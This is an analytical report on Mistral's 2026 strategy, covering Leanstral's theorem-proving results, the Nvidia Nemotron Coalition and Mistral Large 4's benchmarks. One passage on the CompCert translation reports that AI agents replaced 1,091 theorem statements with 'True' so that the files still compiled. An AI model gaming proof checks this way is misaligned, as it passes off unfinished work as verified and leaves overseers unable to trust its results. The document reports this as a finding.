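Mistral argued that testing and fuzzing would typically miss a case like this. That is true of purely random inputs, since only one 64-bit number causes the error. But experienced testers deliberately try the largest and smallest values, and many testing tools do so automatically. In a debug build, the crash would have been obvious. Testing could therefore have found the error too, but Leanstral had the advantage that nobody needed to think of the case.

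#### The other 36 flags

Mistral did not explain the 36 flags that did not lead to a genuine bug. If the system raised a flag only after proving the opposite of a property, as Mistral's description suggests, then all 47 properties really were false of the Lean code. There are still several ways in which the Rust code could be fine:

- Leanstral may have misunderstood the programmer's intention. It might, for example, have required a function to work for every 64-bit number when the rest of the program only ever gives it small ones.
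- The programmer may have chosen the behaviour. Many libraries deliberately crash on invalid input and explain this in their documentation.
- The Lean version may have differed from the Rust program, perhaps because of a simplified description of an outside library.

The first explanation seems most likely for many of them, because Leanstral had to infer the specification from the code. On average, a developer would examine about four flags to find one bug. That is a reasonable amount of work for 57 projects, especially if each flag comes with a proof showing which input breaks the property.

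The results are much less informative about the bugs that the system missed. The July post does not report how many properties Leanstral proved, how many it could neither prove nor disprove, or how much code Aeneas could not translate. A project with no flags may be correct, or the system may have checked very little of it.

### An independent comparison with general models

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides the broadest outside test of Leanstral 1.5. Its test set contains 100 Lean statements, half of them research results that mathematicians have already proved in prose. The rest are textbook theorems and smaller statements used to check whether definitions behave as intended. The researchers hid any existing proofs from the models.

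| System | Solved without tools | Solved with tools or proof search |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | Not tested | 38% |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | Not applicable | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 26.5% | 62% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (Google DeepMind) | Not applicable | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |

Leanstral with tools did about as well as Opus 5 without them. When the general models could run Lean and read its errors, they scored at least 21 points higher than Leanstral. That gap is too large to attribute to chance on 100 problems, even though the researchers ran each model with tools only once.

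The test may understate what Leanstral can do. Mistral strongly recommends using Leanstral with tools for the Lean language server. The researchers gave these tools to the Claude models, but for Leanstral they mention only tools "including the command line". They also describe their results as illustrative, because it is hard to find the best settings for every prover.

Leanstral is also designed to benefit from repeated attempts. On FLTEval, eight attempts raised version 1.5's score by about half. The same proportional gain here would take it from 38% to 57%, roughly what Sonnet 5 scored in a single run. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that extra attempts would narrow the gap without putting Leanstral ahead.

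Leanstral's small size alone does not explain its result, because AlphaProof has only 3 billion parameters and solved 48.7% of the problems by searching through 16,000 simulated steps for each. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with a general Gemini model, cost up to $100 per problem. *Formal Conjectures* gives no cost for Leanstral, so it does not test Mistral's main argument, which is about price.

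Its bibliography lists a Leanstral technical report in the GitHub repository for Mistral's copy of SafeVerify. The report that Mistral promised in March therefore seems to have come out, though the July announcement does not mention it.

### Leanstral inside MAGENTA

Leang and colleagues gave Leanstral 1.5 a narrower job in their MAGENTA system. One model solves a competition problem in prose, a second translates the problem and answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the translation is faithful. Leanstral then writes the proof. If Leanstral fails, the judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or send the problem back to the first model.

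With this system, all four models tested as the first solver scored 100% on 93 problems from three recent competitions. The smallest, K2-Horizon-7B, had scored only 74% on its own. The system also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Leang and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of both Leanstral and the translation model, and again reached 100%. This does not mean that Leanstral and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally good, because both had reached the maximum score. The researchers therefore compared how much work each prover needed on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a competition for American high-school students:

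| Measure | Leanstral 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved without a failed proof returning to the judge | 42% | 17% |
| Tokens the first solver needed before every problem was solved | About 60,000 | About 900,000 |
| Length of a verified proof | About 11,000 tokens | About 20,000 tokens |

Leanstral looks far more efficient on these measures, but they leave out the work it does before submitting a proof. It typically made about 300 internal calls on a successful attempt, and up to 3,000 on the hardest problems. When Leang and colleagues counted those calls, GPT-5.6 Sol was more efficient. That comparison is uncertain, though, because OpenAI's software does not show how much internal work its model does.

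They conclude that Leanstral shifts the cost from individual requests to graphics chips. A team with its own chips can let Leanstral try and fail hundreds of times without paying for each request, but a team that has to rent them may save nothing.

Leang and colleagues also found that the system solved all six Olympiad problems when it got feedback on earlier errors, but only one when each proof attempt started fresh, despite eight to sixteen tries at each problem. Some of that difference has nothing to do with Leanstral, because feedback also let the first model correct a wrong answer, and no prover can prove a false statement. Still, the result is another reason not to expect too much from simply raising *k*.

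In a separate test on AIME 2026, the researchers removed the check on the translations. The system then produced verified proofs for 11 of the 30 problems, but 5 of those proofs gave the wrong answer to the original question. With the check in place, it produced verified proofs for 19 problems, all with the right answer.

### General agents and the place of a specialist

While Mistral was improving Leanstral, other teams used general coding agents for much larger proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which is also the subject of FLTEval. The agents used a general-purpose research model rather than one built for Lean, and proved about 30,300 theorems along the way.

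The agents produced about six billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as Leanstral used for the AVL proof. That is about 200,000 tokens per theorem, well within the range of a single Leanstral run. The difficulty was deciding which theorems to prove and keeping the work consistent. Anthropic reported that its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies.

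The work in FLTEval still has a purpose. In a passage that ajs1998 (2026) quoted on the forum Hacker News, Buzzard rejected the idea that an AI proof of the theorem had left him with nothing to do. He had also promised his funder contributions to Lean's shared library. These have to suit the people who will maintain and reuse them, which proving one theorem by any route does not require.

General agents have also come closer to Mistral's vision of code that arrives with a proof. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a team of agents to translate the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq into Lean. The agents finished in about six weeks and proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. Leanstral's translation from Rocq in March covered a toy language with seven rules for running programs.

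The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra improve the Lean compiler while keeping its proof of correctness intact. After 24 hours of work, programs built with the improved compiler ran 11.7% faster on a set of small tests than those built with the original CompCert. Mistral had described this task in March, where an agent changes a program and proves that the new version is still correct. But the specification already existed, so the agent did not have to work out what "correct" meant.

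People still had to organise and check the work. Wang and colleagues found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements in the first draft with `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the files had still compiled without errors. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, only three gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about coordinating the work.

A general agent may need little special tooling, even for very difficult proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and added a program that checked each proof and returned the errors, allowing up to thirty tries. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once and share memory. It also proved 72 theorems for the unfinished Lean version, and all 318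 theorems in another library, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight.

A specialised system, Axiom's Axiom Prover, leads the public leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems on Lean's website, with 264 solved. But its success gives little support to the case for a small specialist, because Axiom competes on the difficulty of what it can prove, while Leanstral competes on price.

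Leanstral is most useful for proving many theorems that someone has already stated, when a failed attempt costs little. A company with confidential code and its own chips could run it overnight on a long list of small proofs and give the failures to a stronger model. A general agent is better for a single difficult proof or a project that still needs planning, if the company can afford it and can send its code to an outside provider.

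Mistral may stop supporting Leanstral even in that role. Its documentation now marks version 1.5 as deprecated, with a date of 29 September 2026, and describes it as being phased out.

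## The Nemotron Coalition and what a founding seat means

Mistral's founding seat in the Nemotron Coalition came with the job of developing the base model for Nemotron 4 with Nvidia. By early December 2026, neither company had released the base model, and Nvidia expected the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027.

### The eight founding members

In the founding press release, NVIDIA named the members and described what it expected from each:

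| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Models that generate images and video | Skill with images and other media |
| Cursor | A code editor with AI agents | Test data and requirements from real programming work |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Development of the base model with Nvidia |
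| Perplexity | An AI search engine | Experience of developing and running models |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian-language and voice models | Language coverage and voice |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models | Collaboration on data |

Some of these promises are much more specific than others. Cursor's chief executive said his company would supply evaluation datasets. Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines Lab, said only that the lab was keen to support the coalition's mission. Nvidia wrote that members "may contribute" their expertise, so the table shows contributions that Nvidia hoped for but that members may not be obliged to make.

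Nvidia supplies the computers through DGX Cloud, its service for renting large clusters of its chips. It also provides NeMo, its software for training, adapting and testing models. Its researchers work on the base model too.

Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, described the members as pooling data, evaluation systems, research and computing power that companies usually keep to themselves. Nvidia described its aims in similar language, but the only computers it identified were its own, and Cursor's chief executive was the only one in the release to promise any data.

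Nvidia has also described the coalition's scope in two ways. In its keynote recap, it described the partners as supporting six families of models, including Nemotron for language. The press release describes a single shared model, and the coalition's later announcements are also about Nemotron.

### Member, co-developer and owner

Mistral is one of the coalition's eight members and the only one Nvidia named as a developer of the first base model. Nvidia owns the Nemotron name and decides which Nemotron models to release and when. It is less clear who will own the base model, because Nvidia promised to share it openly but did not say who would publish it or under whose name.

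TestingCatalog's *Mistral and Nvidia join forces to co-develop open-source models* (2026) interpreted the coalition as an attempt to turn Nemotron from a single vendor's model into a shared ecosystem. That fairly describes who contributes to Nemotron, but Nvidia still makes the decisions. Mensch said Mistral would take "a leading role" in training the models, but that role gives Mistral no say over the product.

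The main benefit of a founding seat is influence over the model, not exclusive use of it, since anyone will be able to download it. Developers improve a model on whatever they measure, so if they test it on Cursor's programming tasks, it will probably get better at the work Cursor's customers do. Mistral can influence much more, including the model's design and training data. Its researchers also gain experience with a very large training run.

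Mistral is helping a competitor by joining the coalition. Nvidia already offers a stronger open model than Small 4 at about the same size and price. If Nemotron 4 is better still, companies that might have chosen a Mistral model will have another free alternative. This matters less if Mistral earns its money from adapting and running models, because it can do that with Nemotron 4 too.

### What the companies have not disclosed

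Neither the press release nor Mistral's later description of the project mentions money. Nvidia may be giving Mistral free computing time, paying it for its researchers' work, or charging it for part of the training. Free use of several thousand chips would be a large subsidy, while an equal split of the costs would make the project a major expense for a company of Mistral's size.

The release also leaves open whether Mistral could develop a similar base model with another chip company. Nvidia expects members to keep working on their own models, so Mistral is free to compete with Nemotron. The release doesn't rule out early access for members. Nvidia already gives some partners early access. It says NAVER Cloud, a South Korean company, received Nemotron 3 Ultra before it was released and began training its own model with the same architecture.

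In its disclaimer, Nvidia reserves "sole discretion" over the timing of its products. That clearly covers Nemotron 4, but it is unclear whether it also covers the base model, or whether Mistral could publish the base model itself if Nvidia delayed or cancelled its plans.

Nvidia promised to make the model open source but did not name a licence. The most likely choice is OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence for AI models, which Nvidia used for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Mistral used Apache 2.0 for Small 4 and a more restrictive licence of its own for Large 4, so its releases don't show which licence this model will get.

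The two companies also differ on training data. Nvidia publishes datasets and training recipes with its Nemotron models, while Mistral keeps its data secret. If the project follows Nvidia's practice, Mistral will have to publish any data it contributes or leave its private data out. Nemotron 4 will be less open than Nemotron 3 if the project follows Mistral's practice instead.

### How companies develop a base model together

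Mistral and Nvidia have not explained how they divide the work. Any large base model involves roughly these stages:

1. The developers choose a design, including the number of layers, the number and size of the experts, and the way the model splits text into tokens. They train small versions of several designs and use the results to predict which will work best at full size.
2. They collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and poor material, and decide how much of each kind to use. More Hindi makes the model better at Hindi but leaves less room for everything else.
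3. They run the main pre-training on thousands of chips at once. Chips fail regularly in a run of this size, so the developers save copies of the weights and restart from the latest one.
4. Towards the end, they usually switch to better material and longer documents, which teaches the model to handle a long context.
5. They test the base model and compare it with what the small versions predicted.
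6. They post-train it for chat, coding, agents and other uses.

The third stage shows why Nvidia's computers matter. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the algorithm also has to calculate how to change each weight. Take a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

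6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 190 years to finish the run. With 5,000 of them, it would take two weeks if nothing went wrong, plus time for the trial runs.

Nvidia assigned the first five stages to itself and Mistral. It expected the other members to help mainly with post-training and later improvements, by contributing data, tests and knowledge of particular fields. This suits Cursor and LangChain, whose expertise is in how people use finished models, more than it suits Sarvam, because a model acquires most of its ability in a language during pre-training. Sarvam's influence will therefore depend on whether Mistral and Nvidia let it contribute at the second stage.

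Prime Intellect, an American company that joined in June, has given the most detailed account of a member's contribution. It runs a public collection of more than 2,500 reinforcement learning environments, each with a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. An environment for programming might contain a broken program and a set of tests, and reward the model when the tests pass. Prime Intellect (2026) said it would publish everything it contributed at the same time as the Nemotron models, under Apache 2.0 or a similarly permissive Creative Commons licence.

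Prime Intellect also argued that the hard part of building open models is now turning a base model into a reliable agent, rather than pre-training. If so, Mistral's more prominent role in the coalition may not be the more valuable one. But Prime Intellect sells post-training, so it has an interest in promoting this view. Post-training also works much better on a strong base model, which few companies outside the largest laboratories and China can build.

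### How the seat differs from other kinds of deal

The coalition's members are building a product, and one of them will sell hardware to run it. The coalition has little in common with a standards body such as the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical rules that any company can follow and has formal procedures for agreeing on them. Nvidia has not published a charter or voting rules for the coalition.

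The seat is separate from Nvidia's investment in Mistral. In September 2025 Nvidia joined a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, according to the investment news service Longport. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of the funding. The other investors together put in about €400 million, so Nvidia can't have bought more than about 3.4% of Mistral in that round. Mistral later raised another €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to its announcement *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. That will have diluted Nvidia's stake unless Nvidia bought more shares.

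Mistral is also one of Nvidia's customers. Two weeks after GTC, it finalised an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre, or about $60,000 per chip (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*). Mistral will own those chips and can train whatever it likes on them, whereas the coalition's model runs on computers that Nvidia provides.

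Nvidia is therefore Mistral's supplier, shareholder, research partner and competitor. These roles give Nvidia several reasons to want Mistral to succeed, but they also give Mistral good reason to avoid a dispute over who controls the base model.

### Earlier and later ties with Nvidia

| Date | Deal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Mistral NeMo | Joint development of a model |
| June 2025 | Mistral Nemotron | A model available only with Nvidia's software |
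| September 2025 | Funding round | Investment |
| December 2025 | Mistral 3 | Tuning for Nvidia hardware |
| March 2026 | Nemotron Coalition | Joint development of a base model |
| March 2026 | 13,800 chips | Purchase |
| October 2026 | Engineering software | Joint development of tools and tests |

Mistral NeMo is the closest precedent for the coalition's project. Mistral and Nvidia developed this 12-billion-parameter model together, trained it on DGX Cloud and released both the base model and a chat version under Apache 2.0. This shows that they can finish a joint model and release it openly, but the model was small enough to run on a single chip, so the risks and costs were much lower than the coalition's.

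Mistral and Nvidia released one shared model openly, but Mistral Nemotron is a less encouraging precedent. According to Nvidia, it was exclusive to NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a paid software package, when the company presented it in 2025. Nvidia has publicly promised to open the coalition's model, so a similar restriction is unlikely, but the company could still offer paying customers a better post-trained version.

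Nvidia's contribution to Mistral 3, the model family Mistral released in December 2025, was to make the models run faster. A server has to spread the experts of the largest model, Mistral Large 3, over many chips, which constantly exchange data. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips closely enough for them to exchange it quickly.

Nvidia also stored numbers in a 4-bit format and separated reading the prompt from writing the answer, according to its technical post. Because the two tasks differ, a server handles long prompts better if it assigns them to different chips. Nvidia reported that Large 3 ran ten times faster on the new system than on the older H200, but its announcement did not specify the workload or whether the comparison was per chip.

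Tuning of this kind changes a model's speed and cost but barely affects what it can do. In the coalition, Nvidia's engineers can influence the design before training starts. A model designed for Nvidia's newest systems is likely to run well on them but may run less well on other companies' chips.

The agreement of 21 October 2026 is separate from the coalition and concerns engineering software that calculates how a design will behave before anyone builds it, such as how air will flow around a car. A detailed simulation can take hours or days. Mistral develops physics models that learn from past simulations and can estimate a new result much faster, though less exactly. It plans to combine these models with Large 4 and with Nvidia's software for simulation and 3D scenes.

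The companies want to connect the steps in a loop. An agent could change the shape of a part, use a physics model to estimate the effect, run a full simulation of the most promising versions and use the results to improve the physics model. The companies also promised public tests and open datasets. Some of the tests will measure whether agents can use engineering and chip-design tools correctly, how long they take and how much computing they use.

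Mistral and Nvidia will both sell products that these tests evaluate, so they have an incentive to choose tasks that suit their own technology. Publishing the tests and data at least lets others check for this. The October post contained no results or release dates.

### Why Nvidia supports open models

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and giving away a good model can help it sell more of them. A bank that downloads an open model has to buy or rent chips to run it, and will often choose Nvidia's. If the bank pays for a closed model instead, the model's developer chooses the chips, and some developers, such as Google, design their own.

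Nvidia gives a different reason. Kari Briski, its vice president for generative AI, said in August that every company and country needs access to advanced open models for safety, security and innovation (*Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a country that builds its own AI on Nemotron will probably also buy Nvidia's chips.

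Forrester analyst Charlie Dai took a view between the two in ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* (2026). He argued that openness is becoming less about saving money and more about control and making different systems work together. He also expected agents to create lasting demand for computing, which benefits Nvidia most. He was commenting on Nvidia's open-source announcements in general and did not assess whether the coalition's terms were good for its members.

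*NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition* (Niels, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, described the coalition as a Western alternative to the Chinese open-weight models that many companies run on their own servers. The post put Nvidia's investment at $26 billion over five years. Nvidia's press release gives no budget for the coalition, so that figure probably covers all of Nvidia's work on open models.

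Competition with China explains only part of Nvidia's interest. ITPro has also reported that Huang called Chinese models such as Kimi K3 "excellent" and told customers not to be put off by misconceptions about their security. Nvidia would be unlikely to recommend Chinese models if its main aim were to defeat them, but it has good reason to do so as a chip maker, because it can profit from any open model that runs on its hardware.

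Nvidia adapts its argument to its audience. In Berlin in October, it presented Nemotron and its other open models as advancing Europe's "sovereign intelligence" (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). Six weeks later in Washington, it announced more open models, including Nemotron 4, as a way to advance American technology leadership. Both claims can be partly true, because anyone can run an open model in either place. But Nvidia, an American company, will decide what goes into Nemotron 4, even though Mistral, a French company, is helping to build it.

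### Progress by December 2026

On 4 June, before the coalition had a model of its own, NVIDIA announced four more members, bringing the total to twelve. The new members were H Company from France, NAVER Cloud from South Korea, and Nous Research and Prime Intellect from the United States.

On the same day, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, "with contributions from the Nemotron Coalition", but did not explain what these were. In the same post, Nvidia described the coalition's joint base model as still to come, so Nemotron 3 Ultra was a separate model. The members had been working together for less than three months, so they probably contributed mostly to post-training and testing.

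In August the technology publication The Information reported that the largest Nemotron 4 model would have at least a trillion parameters. According to BNN Bloomberg, the report cited employees who said final training was unfinished but the model could be ready as early as late autumn. Nvidia confirmed only that it was working on Nemotron 4.

In an October post about engineering software, Mistral described the joint base model as work in progress. Nvidia was still extending the previous generation, and on the same day Briski presented two new models, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt.

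On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that Nemotron 4 Super would be the first model in the new family, due in early 2027. It said a new architecture would generate tokens five times faster, and that the coalition had gained new partners in cybersecurity. *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a larger model, Ultra, and a smaller one, Lightning, will follow. Super had about 120 billion parameters in the previous generation, so the trillion-parameter model is more likely to be Ultra, which has no announced release date.

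Nvidia originally said the base model that Mistral is helping to develop would underpin the whole Nemotron 4 family, but it is now unclear which models will use it. The three sizes can't share one set of weights, but developers can cut a large model down and train the smaller version to imitate it. They can also train each size separately, in which case the models would share only data and methods, a much weaker sense of "underpin".

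In its December summary, Nvidia credited the coalition with "data, expertise and domain intelligence", which is what it had asked of the ordinary members. It did not mention a base model developed with Mistral. This is only weak evidence that the plan has changed, because such summaries are short and Mistral had confirmed the project only six weeks earlier. But Nvidia could release Nemotron 4 Super before the joint base model is ready, and Mistral's part in that release might then be no larger than Cursor's.

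## What the package says about Mistral's direction

People have read at least four strategies into Mistral's GTC announcements, and each would lead the company to act differently. These interpretations can now be checked against what Mistral has done since. It has released a model almost nine times the size of Small 4, raised €3 billion and begun building data centres on a large scale.

### Four readings and a doubt

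The services reading starts from the fact that Mistral gives away much of what it makes:

1. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so Mistral cannot charge much for the model alone.
2. Large organisations want models that know their documents and run under their control, and few have the staff to train one.
3. Mistral therefore uses free models to attract customers, and earns its money by adapting and running them.

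Mensch defended Mistral's trade secrets in roughly these terms in 2025. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) took the same view in July, arguing that calling Mistral the French answer to OpenAI misses the point because the company mainly installs its tools in large companies and public administrations.

The small-model reading comes from Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and technology chief. When Forge launched, he said that smaller models cannot be as good as larger ones on every topic, and that customising them lets Mistral choose what to emphasise and what to drop. The argument runs:

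1. A small model is cheap to run but has limited capacity.
2. Most companies need a model for a few tasks, not for everything.
3. Training can strengthen those tasks at the expense of the rest.
4. Mistral should therefore build small specialists and leave the largest models to richer rivals.

Leanstral is the purest example in the package.

One interpretation of the announcements is that Mistral sells sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign provider.

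1. Governments and regulated companies fear that a foreign provider could cut them off or expose their data.
2. American laboratories that keep their weights secret cannot fully remove that fear.
3. Mistral is European, publishes weights and runs its own data centres.
4. Some customers will therefore choose Mistral even when its models are not the best.

Mistral is the loudest proponent of this view. French commentators share it, but for less flattering reasons. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the developers' site Developpez, describes a company that lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, then repositioned itself from a direct rival of OpenAI to a specialist in European digital sovereignty. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* judged that Mistral had clearly fallen behind in language models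 but might well find a market of its own.

The Nvidia reading follows from the coalition:

1. Training a leading base model is very expensive for a company of Mistral's size.
2. Nvidia has the chips, and profits when good open models exist.
3. Mistral has agreed to develop a base model that Nvidia will use for its own family.
4. Mistral's general models will therefore gradually give way to Nemotron, and Mistral will become one of its contributors.

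Hardly anyone states the conclusion that baldly. TestingCatalog's account of Nemotron as a shared ecosystem leans towards it.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that companies save announcements for big conferences because reporters are watching, and an Nvidia partner has an obvious reason to choose GTC. If Mistral had several unrelated projects nearly ready in March, it would have announced them in the same week with or without a plan. The shared date is therefore almost no evidence of a strategy, and each of the four readings needs other evidence.

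### Mistral Large 4

The most informative later event is the release of Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, as a public preview on 6 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and accepts text and images. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a review of the model, Maier (2026) reports that it sends each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one. Small 4 does the same. It therefore looks more like a smaller version of Mistral's general design than part of a separate strategy for small models.

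Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the cluster is in France and uses 10 megawatts. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told her that this was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

The power figure of 10 megawatts suggests 3,800 graphics chips rather than 7,600. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) describes each Grace Blackwell unit as two graphics chips combined with an ordinary processor, which would make 7,600 graphics chips. But Mistral's next French site will have 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts, or about 3.2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other uses. At that rate, 10 megawatts supports about 3,100 chips, which is much closer to 3,800.

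Training took about two months, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). That is plausible, because 3,800 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each could pre-train a model of this size on 20 trillion tokens in under three weeks, which leaves time for more data, breakdowns and reinforcement learning.

For the reinforcement learning, Mistral built software that runs tens of thousands of attempts at once. It assembles each task from standard parts, such as a search engine, a sandbox for running code, and a test that scores the result. The attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them to update the weights. The attempts and the weight updates ran independently, so a slow task did not hold up the rest. Mistral says it offers customers the same environment through Forge.

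#### The preview and its ranking

Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points on its Intelligence Index. That put it 64th of 225 models, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* (Downing, 2026) lists Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as Chinese developers with higher-scoring open models. Artificial Analysis chose a more positive headline, that France was now home to the most intelligent model outside the US and China.

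Mistral described the model as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and significantly better than any open-weight model from the US or Europe. Both claims are defensible for early October, although the second excludes China, where most of the best open models come from.

Three weeks later the American half had become doubtful. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article from a French news site written by AI agents, reports that Artificial Analysis replaced its index on 27 October with a version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4 fell to 25, level with an American open model, Muse Spark Open. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, so the fall was not specific to Mistral. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

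One explanation is that open models had learned more from the public tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Another is that closed models are especially good at the kind of tasks that were added. The two versions of the index are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but buyers have reason to discount the 38.

#### The released weights

On 29 October Mistral published the weights of an improved version, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

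| Measure | Preview | Released model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, old version | 38 | Not available | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 39 |
| Intelligence Index, new version | 25 | 26 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| Cost per task on the new index | $4.21 | $2.06 | Small 4: $0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 28% | 41% | GLM-5.3: 40% |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 50% | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 57% |

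The extra training made the model much better at coding in a terminal but barely changed its general score. According to Artificial Analysis, the training also halved the cost of a task. Maier places the released model tenth of 23 in Artificial Analysis's comparison and notes that Mistral's own model card ranks it behind the leading Chinese open models.

The lower cost matters because the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, according to Artificial Analysis. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the preview's running cost its biggest flaw. If its rivals' costs have not changed, Large 4 still costs about twice as much as they do.

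When Mistral AI released Large 4, it called the model the best open-weight model for coding. Large 4 leads by one point on Terminal-Bench and by 19.7% to 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. It scored 48% on Artificial Analysis's broader Coding Agent Index, a result Mistral described as "effectively tied" with the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Nolan reported Mistral as saying that Large 4 narrowly topped that index, but the post ranks GLM-5.3 first. A tie is still a good result, especially since Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task.

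Mistral had reported a combined coding score of 49.8% for the preview, the average of three tests. The released model scored 48% on the index, even though its score on one of those tests was 13 points higher. If the index still averaged the same three tests, the other two scores would have had to fall by about nine points each. Artificial Analysis probably changed the tests or the way it ran them, so the two combined scores can't be used to measure progress.

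The claims about cybersecurity are weaker. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model in the field, but it ranks third on the Cyber Index in Mistral's own chart, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The preview had scored 82% on one part of the index, which requires a model to reproduce and repair a real flaw, and Mistral called this the highest score of any model. Stanciuc (2026) gives 79% for the released version, the same as MiMo, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Several of the best closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task, so the ranking partly measures refusal policies rather than skill, as Maier points out.

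### Selling the work around the model

Large 4 supports the services reading in one respect. The jump from 28% to 41% in three weeks is the best public evidence for Forge, because Mistral achieved it in the same environment that Forge customers use. But those customers don't get the same researchers or the same number of chips. At the earlier rate of 33 billion tokens a day, three weeks of attempts would cost almost $1.5 million at Large 4's list price of $2.10 per million output tokens, excluding the cost of updating the model's weights. Companies with narrower tasks would need far less, though Mistral has not published how much.

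The licence for Large 4, which stops others from selling hosting of the model without Mistral's agreement, fits less well. If Mistral earned money only by adapting models, unrestricted hosting by others would help advertise them. The restriction makes more sense if Mistral also wants to earn money from running them.

In August, Mistral also announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that its platform would host open models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. These would come with the same regional controls and service commitments as Mistral's own models. In the same post, Mistral wrote that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. When Mistral rents out a competitor's model, it is selling the service and the control, so the reading of Mistral as a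 services business has held up well, and those services now include hosting.

### The bet on small models

The view that Mistral meant to focus on small models and leave the largest to others held up less well, because Mistral trained a model with a trillion parameters. In October, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) also reported its chief executive's claim that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within a few months. At the end of that month, the gap on the new index was at least 32 points.

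Mistral has not replaced Small 4 and is phasing out Leanstral. Large 4 also gives customers less reason to choose Medium 3.5. On the new index, Medium 3.5 scores 5 and costs $1.04 per task, while Large 4 at its medium reasoning setting scores 23 and costs $1.41, about a third more.

Lacroix's argument still applies to Mistral's smaller models. Small 4 costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Large 4, and a company that sorts a million messages a day doesn't need Large 4's extra ability. Mistral also says that Large 4 will be the foundation for a new generation of specialised models, and it still sells specialised models for reading documents and for speech. So Mistral still plans to choose what to emphasise, but only after training a very large general model, which on the small-model reading it would not have needed.

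### Nvidia's model family and the conference date

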